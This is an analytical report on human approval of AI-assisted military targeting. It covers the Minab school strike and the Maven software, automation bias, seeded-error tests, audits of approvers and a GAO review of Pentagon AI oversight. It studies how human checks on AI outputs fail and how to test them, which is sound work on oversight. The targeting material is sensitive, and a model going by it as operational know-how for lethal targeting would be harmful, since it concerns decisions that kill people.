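Defence against missiles is the clearest case. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 900 metres per second, will arrive in 28 seconds. If an interceptor has to leave while the missile is still at least ten kilometres away, the crew has less than 17 seconds to launch it. An officer whose response times match those in the veto example would approve the launch in time for about 74% of such missiles. The other 26% would get through because she had not answered in time, and several missiles at once would be worse. The rule that silence means no attack protects the truck, but here it would leave the ship undefended whenever the officer answered too late, which could kill the crew.

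A veto or an advance authorization is then the only workable order, but this depends on two conditions besides speed. The first is that the missile is coming towards the defenders, so they can't wait for better information. The second is that they can describe the threat well in advance, which is often possible because few harmless things fly at a ship at 900 metres per second. As far as the crew could tell, the Tornado met the first condition. The second was not met, because the criteria were so broad that an ordinary descent to an airfield fitted them.

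Attackers who expect to lose contact with their drones make a similar argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation call this the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a weapon that needs approval is useless when the enemy jams its radio link. They add that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest in this case, because nobody can call the weapon back. Unlike the ship's crew, an attacker can usually tolerate having the drone return or abandon the attack when it loses contact. A commander may decide that he cannot accept losing the target, but he is then choosing to let the machine decide. The same is true of the truck. His case is nearly as good as the ship's if the launcher is about to fire at his troops, but much weaker if the launcher is only driving under some trees.

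Even in missile defence, people can decide when the machine may act alone. During the war in Iraq, Patriot crews had nine missile engagements in 30 days of friendly air traffic. If the batteries had been set to fire automatically only during the hour around each engagement, they would have been in that mode for nine hours instead of 720, and exposed about one-eightieth as many friendly flights to an automatic mistake. To limit automatic fire in this way, a battery needs early warning of an attack and a good link to headquarters, which the crew that shot down the Tornado did not have.

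## What a person needs to understand and contest an output

Requiring an approver's consent does little good if everything on her screen supports the nomination. She needs evidence to contest it, but she doesn't need to understand the mathematics inside the software. For the truck, she would benefit greatly from knowing that the software based its label on the shape of the tubes in this morning's video and has no category for irrigation pipes.

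### Five conditions and how to check them

| Condition | What it means for the truck | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence she can trace | She can open the picture behind the label and see when the drone took it | Take 20 past nominations and time approvers as they look for the original item and its date |
| A view of what speaks against the output | Last spring's images of the same truck carrying pipes reach her screen | Search the archives for evidence against past nominations, and count how often approvers received it |
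| Time | She can look at both before the truck reaches the trees | Compare the minutes she needs with the minutes she has |
| Authority to refuse | Her "no" or "not yet" stands unless new evidence arrives | Follow refused nominations and count how many another officer approved on the same evidence |
| No penalty for refusing | Her refusals don't count against her | Read what appraisals reward, and compare the later postings of officers who refused often and rarely |

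A database record usually has more than one date. A clerk may have edited it last week even though it is based on a ten-year-old picture, so the approver needs the date of the picture.

The last two conditions are hard to check where officers never refuse a nomination. The nominations may be excellent, or refusing may hurt an officer's career, and an evaluator will probably have to ask officers in private to find out which. The penalty for refusing can be informal. For example, the Israeli source said that his superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced.

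### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people killed, including 120 children.

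The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public therefore knows about the American decisions mostly from unnamed officials. In September, a UN fact-finding mission published a non-binding report that found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

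The site's history is better documented because commercial satellites photographed it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) places the school fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2013 both were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area was visible by 2017. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people who seem to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*. The school also had a website.

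The main US targeting database still listed the place as a Guard Corps facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. It also repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already shows a soccer pitch and painted play markings. The officials' image may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building and nobody recognized it as a school.

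The software staff used to prepare targets displayed alerts on records that needed checking again, and a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the target list. CNN's sources say that senior commanders approved such sites anyway, including the one at Minab, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that staff had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

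Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts. Such teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. No one from these teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

### What is known about the role of AI

Staff at Central Command used Maven to prepare the target lists, and it cut hours of work to minutes. Officials involved in the investigation say that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. In Skitka's terms this would be an omission error, because staff took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

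Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for data quality, but that users may come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. Albergotti's sources blame people, not AI. These accounts can all be true, since some people failed to correct a record and others assumed that the software would flag the error.

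It is still unknown whether Maven nominated the school or moved it up a list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had been used to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reports, and no published finding answers their question. Claims that a language model chose the school are speculation. Headlines that blame an "AI kill chain" also go beyond the evidence, since the officials describe an accumulation of smaller errors and the database had listed the site as military for years.

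### Where an objection could have stopped the strike

| Step | Grounds for an objection | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | The changes to the site | A link to the main database, and someone who had to answer the note |
| Updating records before the war | Recent satellite images | Time, which staff spent on other targets first |
| Senior officer's approval of a flagged site | The alert that the data was old | A check before approval |
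| Civilian-harm review | Images, maps, the school's website | Staff to do it |
| Final approval | None in the old record | Any sign that the record was wrong |

The easiest chance to correct the record came in 2019, when there was no time pressure. Responsibility for the record seems to have been spread widely, as The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were looking at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as well as Central Command. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens after they do. Any legal adviser could ask their own headquarters the same two questions. He also wrote that US intelligence had warned that the school should come off the list, a stronger claim than the press accounts of the analyst's note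 support.

The senior officer's approval was the best chance to contest the output just before the strike. He had the authority to refuse and a reason to ask for a new picture. But the alert concerned only the age of the data, and if most fixed sites carried one, it did little to distinguish this one. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare an old image of a site with a recent one, checking a thousand sites would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. If each check took two hours, it would take 250 analysts one working day. Either way, commanders could have put off attacks on the sites that nobody had checked.

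There may have been military reasons to hit many places at once, before Iranian forces could scatter, but a building, unlike a vehicle, can't move under tree cover after four minutes. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours because the administration had ordered an overwhelming assault, and that order largely caused the shortage of time.

By the final approval, it was probably too late to catch the error. As Albergotti notes, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Changing the order of human and machine judgments would not have helped, because an officer who recorded her own view first, from the same record, would also have seen a naval base. Separate judgments could have exposed the error only if one of them had been based on recent images.

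Few other approvers have been able to learn from the case what to ask about their own targets. According to Cohen, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, and as of early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

### Ten reports that count as one

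A long list of evidence can make a bad nomination look well supported when several items come from the same source. The coverage of Minab repeats sources in this way. Aydogan, Antena 3 and Straight Arrow News retell one CNN report, which had three sources, while Hindustan Times, Zee News and NDTV retell one Bloomberg investigation. The six articles therefore draw on two investigations, and some officials may have spoken to both CNN and Bloomberg.

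The effect of repetition can be worked out with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose that one in 100 trucks carrying tubes like these is a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. A roadside spotter reports "launcher" for 60% of real launchers and 20% of the other trucks. His report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the officer multiplies the odds by it:

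odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If ten spotters independently report a launcher, she multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total, which gives odds of about 596 to 1. But if nine of the reports copy the first, each copy has a ratio of 1, because it would repeat the first report whatever the truck was carrying. The odds are then 3 to 99.

Now suppose she sees what look like pipe couplings, which are visible on half of pipe trucks but seem to appear on only 1% of launchers. The likelihood ratio for a launcher over a pipe truck is then 1/50.

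| What the ten reports are | Combined ratio | Chance of a launcher | Chance after she sees the couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent sightings | 59,049 | 99.8% | 92% |
| One sighting, nine reports with a ratio of 1.2 each | 15.5 | 14% | 0.3% |
| One sighting and nine copies | 3 | 2.9% | 0.06% |

If she wrongly treats the copies as independent, she will approve the attack even after seeing the couplings, because nine repetitions will outweigh good contrary evidence.

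Software that merges sources can hide the fact that several reports share one origin. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, some of which may draw on the same original observation. The older intelligence used for the war came from two databases, the newer of which is meant to replace the older. If one database had taken its entry for Minab from the other, their agreement would not have confirmed the entry. A screen that grouped reports by origin ("one spotter, 6:10 a.m., repeated nine times") would save the officer from having to work out how many were independent.

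Searching only for supporting evidence creates a similar problem. Suppose she asks a language-model agent to find evidence that the truck is a launcher, and the archive holds 200 items about its owner, its route and the places it stops. If 5% of items look suspicious for an ordinary truck and 15% for a launcher, the agent should find about ten suspicious items if the truck is ordinary and 30 if it is a launcher. It returns ten, with a persuasive summary. Ten out of 200 is a sign that the truck is ordinary, but she can't know that unless the agent also reports how many items it searched. She should also have it search just as hard for evidence of pipes.

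### Explanations, confidence figures and forced reflection

Explaining an output, which is the usual proposal, can make people rely on it more even when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on the wrong ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results favour giving people evidence they can trace over fluent reasons. In *Black Box Warfare*, too, the personnel's wariness of software disappeared when they received more detail.

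Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that confidence figures helped people judge when to trust a model but did not by themselves make the joint decisions more accurate. A confidence figure may also measure the wrong thing. Software could correctly match a building in Minab to its record with 99% confidence, even though the record was wrong about what the building was for.

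Making people think before they see a machine's advice works better than only explaining the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The experiment is old and tested an easy civilian task, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for targeting.

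Showing people the strongest evidence against an output best fits the problem at Minab. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims. People worked faster with a language model's explanations than with search results and found them about as helpful overall, but relied on them too much when they were wrong. Giving people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but was not significantly better than giving them search results alone. Intelligence agencies have long taught a similar method by hand, in which analysts list rival hypotheses and look for evidence against each. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 analysts and found only mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and some signs that it made judgments less consistent.

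After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the intelligence again for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors it misses, and staff who once expected Maven to flag old data may now trust the new function too much.

When the target is a building listed days ahead, there is time for all of these remedies. With the truck, there are only four minutes. A 30-second wait would use an eighth of that, and recording a judgment first took participants 14 seconds under time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. Reading two full arguments could take longer than either. The date of the evidence, the number of independent sources and one contrary item take seconds to read if the software has them ready, so a fast procedure should include them.

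### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Experienced people do sometimes catch a machine's errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which to investigate. A technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

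Once the county introduced the tool, staff decisions moved closer to its scores, so the staff weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The study can't show that each override was right for the child, since even a corrected score is an estimate. It is still stronger evidence than most laboratory experiments, because the decisions and errors were real.

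The staff had heard the caller's account, which the score left out, and could look up the family's records. Many had done the work before the tool arrived, and they had more than a few seconds to decide. An approver in targeting may have none of these advantages. She may see only the record that the software used, and an enemy may have staged what the drone films. The people who approved the strike on Minab apparently had no source comparable to the caller, though a recent photograph might have served as one.

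### Losing the skill to object

Someone who only confirms a machine's findings gets less practice at reaching their own. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

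A drop of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The study also doesn't show whether the skill comes back with practice.

Research on pilots suggests which skills people lose first when they rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Contesting a nomination mostly requires this kind of thinking.

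New officers may never acquire the skill. In a randomized experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

None of this evidence comes from targeting staff, so the risk for them is plausible but unproven. The precaution takes so little effort that it is worth taking anyway. A staff that reviews 29 nominations an hour could receive one in 20 of them, or one or two an hour, without the software's label, and later learn the correct answer where there is one. Better explanations may also help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people, who later decided better on their own if the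 AI had explained how its choice differed from the one they were likely to make. Such an explanation would show the officer what distinguishes a launch tube from an irrigation pipe, so she could look for it herself in the next video.

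## Testing whether the human decision changes outcomes

An approver can have good evidence, enough time and full authority to refuse, and still approve the wrong strikes. A headquarters can detect this only by testing the approver on nominations whose correct answers someone else knows. It can do this in exercises before adopting an order of decisions. Once the order is in use, it also needs to audit past decisions and review the logs, and it should repeat the exercises whenever the software, the threshold or the theatre changes. The commander should write down in advance how many wrong strikes and lost targets he would accept, because after months of work on a system almost any result can seem good enough.

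### Two approvers with the same override rate

The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of the machine's nominations that an approver rejects. Suppose two approvers each review the same 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are wrong, and each rejects 100 nominations.

| | Wrong nominations rejected, of 100 | Right nominations rejected, of 900 | Override rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
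| Approver A | 80 | 20 | 10% | about 78 points |
| Approver B | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0 |

*Discrimination* here means the rejection rate for wrong nominations minus the rejection rate for right ones. A rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 2.2% of right ones, so its discrimination is 77.8 percentage points. B rejects 10% of each, so its discrimination is zero and, like the earlier approver who rejected at random, it leaves the list no more accurate. A commander who orders his staff to refuse at least one nomination in ten may well turn A into B, because random refusals meet the quota as well as careful ones do.

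Civilian data show that people can overrule software often yet discriminate only weakly between its right and wrong answers. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the software kept their own answer about 71% of the time. They did so in 80% of cases when the software was wrong and 66% when it was right, a difference of only 14 points. When the cases in which they agreed with the software from the start are included, they rejected roughly 45% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, a difference of 27 points.

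A report that gives only discrimination can also mislead. An approver who rejects 98% of wrong nominations and 20% of right ones also scores 78 points. She approves two wrong strikes, compared with 20 for A, but rejects 180 valid targets, compared with 20 for A. Reports should therefore state both rejection rates.

### Seeded errors and how many to use

To calculate either rate, testers have to know which nominations were wrong. They can know this in an exercise by adding *seeded errors*, which are wrong nominations mixed in with right ones, such as a pipe truck labelled "launcher" or a building listed based on a ten-year-old picture. Each seeded error should be a mistake the software could plausibly make, and it should arrive without warning and at the pace officers will face in operations. Testers can tell the staff that such tests happen without saying when. They must use a training system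 with no link to weapons, because a seeded error in a live queue could kill someone.

The approver also needs some way to catch each seeded error. If the only contrary evidence is in a database she can't open, as with the analyst's note on Minab, her approval reveals a fault in the process and is weak evidence about her own judgment. Testers should count those cases separately.

Suppose the officers catch every seeded error. If they really miss a share *p* of such errors, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is

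(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller still at higher miss rates. Testers who see no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

| Seeded errors, none missed | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 100 | above 3% |
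| 300 | above 1% |

Small tests are much better at exposing a poor approver than at showing that an approver is good. An officer who misses one error in five has a 96% chance of missing at least one of 14. But if 30 officers see ten seeded errors each and nobody misses any, the testers learn a good deal about the group's average miss rate and very little about any one officer. The errors also have to vary, because if all 300 were versions of the irrigation pipes, the test would show only that officers can recognize irrigation pipes.

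The right nominations in the exercise matter as well, since an officer who refuses everything will catch all 300 errors.

### Why rare errors are hard to stage

If the software is wrong once in 50 nominations, a realistic exercise needs 15,000 nominations to include 300 errors. Three approvers who together review 29 an hour would need about 517 hours, or 65 eight-hour days. Testers can cut this to 13 days by making one nomination in ten wrong, but approvers who keep finding mistakes become suspicious, so the exercise will probably make them look more vigilant than they are in ordinary use. Testers would do better to keep errors rare and combine the results of many exercises over a year, as long as the software and procedures stay much the same.

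Realistic errors are also difficult to create for a test. A real mistake usually comes with records that support it, so testers who invent one have to alter the map, the image dates and the intelligence summary consistently. Otherwise, officers may notice the forgery instead of the mistake.

The best errors to seed in a test are ones the same system has made before. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that units document both the flaws of their decision-support systems and the mistakes of their users. Testers could draw on those records, with names and places changed. But the records include only errors that somebody discovered, and they won't include an enemy's new decoys. If officers catch all 300 seeded errors, the result is therefore evidence only that they catch errors of those kinds when they know, at some level, that they are in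 an exercise.

### Comparing the orders on the same cases

Seeded errors test how officers perform under one order of decisions. To choose between orders, testers need to run the same cases under each, and also with the machine alone and the person alone for comparison.

An officer who has seen a case will remember it, so testers should divide officers at random among three groups: unaided, advice first and judgment first. They can also run the software alone on the same cases. Much as Berger and colleagues did, they can then calculate the result of separate judgments by applying the combining rule to the software's answers and those of the unaided officers. This avoids the need for a fourth group, but officers who know that somebody else will also judge the case may look less carefully. A headquarters that favours separate judgments should therefore try them with real pairs before relying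 on the calculation.

A hypothetical test includes 200 launchers and 200 ordinary vehicles. When the officer and the software make separate judgments, an attack requires both to report a launcher.

| Order | Launchers missed | Ordinary vehicles approved | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Person alone | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| Advice first | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Judgment first | 40 | 13 | 53 |
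| Separate judgments | 60 | 5 | 65 |

The software's advice cut officers' errors from 64 to 46, but the software made only 40 errors by itself, so by this count the officers made its results worse. A developer could truthfully report only the drop from 64 to 46, so a test should compare the team with its best member, and not just with the unaided person. If the officers had been better alone than with advice, the headquarters would do better to switch the advice off.

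The best arrangement depends on how bad each kind of error is. If approving an attack on an ordinary vehicle is three times as bad as missing a launcher, the weighted error totals are 80 for the machine alone (20 + 3 × 20), 82 for advice first, 79 for judgment first and 75 for separate judgments. Separate judgments have the lowest total, even though they had the most errors in the table.

The mix of cases matters even more. Half of the test vehicles were launchers, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles. At the same error rates, the machine alone would miss ten launchers in that example and approve attacks on 990 ordinary vehicles, while separate judgments would miss 30 launchers and approve about 248 such attacks. The machine alone would be preferable only if missing a launcher were more than 37 times as bad as attacking an ordinary vehicle. Testers can measure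 error rates efficiently with a balanced set of cases, but they have to recalculate the results for the mix of vehicles in real traffic before anyone ranks the orders of decision.

Testers should record both kinds of error, how long each decision took, which evidence the officer opened and every change of mind. Suppose the judgment-first officers began with 64 errors, corrected 17 of them after seeing the advice and changed six right answers to wrong ones. They would end with the 53 errors in the table, but the net improvement of 11 would not show the six cases in which the advice did harm, which an investigator would want to examine first. Advice-first officers never state an unaided view, so testers can estimate how much the advice harmed their decisions only by comparing them with the unaided group.

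The test should include a period when the software performs unusually badly and the officers don't know it. A decision order that relies heavily on the machine may perform best in normal conditions and worst when an enemy changes his camouflage. CSET recommends that units be certified regularly and that operators in lethal operations pass examinations. The result of one desert exercise shouldn't be enough to certify a unit for operations in a city.

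### Auditing real decisions

Once an order of human and machine decisions is in use, nobody has a list of correct decisions to check the results against. Staff may learn what an approved strike hit, but refused nominations often go unexamined, so staff never learn whether those refusals were right. An audit can provide this information by having analysts judge a random sample of approvals and refusals again, with later images and more time, without being told which nominations were approved.

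Suppose approvers accepted 900 nominations last month and refused 100, and auditors re-examine 50 of each. They find that 2 of the accepted nominations and 40 of the refused ones were wrong. At those rates, the approvers accepted 36 wrong nominations over the month and refused 80, so they caught 69% of the wrong ones. They also refused about 2% of the right ones. Their discrimination, the difference between these two percentages, is 67 points.

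The estimate is imprecise. Two mistakes in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the approvers could have caught as many as 95% of the wrong nominations or as few as 39%. Auditors should spend most of their time on approvals, because they outnumber rejections and mistakes among them kill people. Auditors also need evidence that the approvers lacked. If they rely on the same outdated record, they will repeat the approvers' error and mark the mistaken approval as correct.

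### Signs of nominal approval in the logs

Logs cover every decision and take little effort to search. They can contain signs that an approver is approving in name only, but nearly every such sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Review times are nearly uniform | The staff follow a fixed checklist, or the screen imposes a minimum time | See whether doubtful cases take longer than clear ones |
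| Refusals vanish as volume rises | Someone raised the threshold on busy days, so the nominations are better | Audit busy and quiet hours separately |
| Written reasons copy the machine's wording | The form fills in the text, or the wording is accurate | See whether the officer ever cites evidence that the machine left out |
| The officer approves without opening the evidence | She watched the same video live on another screen | Ask her, and check what the other screens showed |
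| Under judgment first, her final answer always matches the machine's | The cases are easy and the machine is good | Look at cases that the machine got wrong |

A drop in refusals on busy nights deserves the quickest response. An approver who rejects 10% of nominations on quiet nights and 1% on busy ones has probably stopped checking when busy, unless the nominations also changed. The commander can then reduce the number of incoming nominations or add approvers, as in the queue example, without first deciding whether the approver is at fault.

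Uniform decision times and copied reasons become less reliable warning signs once they affect officers' appraisals, because officers who know this can pause before clicking and paraphrase the reasons. Evaluators should use the logs to choose which decisions to audit, and judge individual officers by the audit.

### The US review of ten military AI projects

On October 14, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy's six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, include testing AI systems and monitoring them in use. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, such as military services and defence agencies, and asked each about one project. The uses it examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

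EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the answers were mixed. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

The four offices that answered "no" when asked whether they had identified risks may be more worrying than the six that answered "yes", because an office that has identified risks has at least looked for them. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

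The uncertainty about monitoring matters more directly for approvers, because nobody can calculate how many wrong outputs they rejected unless someone records which outputs turned out to be wrong. Even the seven projects with monitoring may not provide that figure, since a team can track the software's accuracy without tracking how officers respond to its outputs.

The review provides little evidence about approvers and does not prove whether they approve without real scrutiny, because officials described their own projects and GAO did not test anyone's decisions. The ten projects are under 3% of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautions against generalizing from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the war with Iran and Hegseth's "AI-first" memo, although GAO updated the project summaries to March 2026.

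The Pentagon may not have the staff to test whether human approval changes outcomes. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing needs but had not acted on it by October 22. Congress could get evidence about approvers without waiting for the division to be staffed. It could require each unit that uses targeting software to report, from its latest exercise, how many right and wrong nominations its approvers saw and what share of each they rejected.
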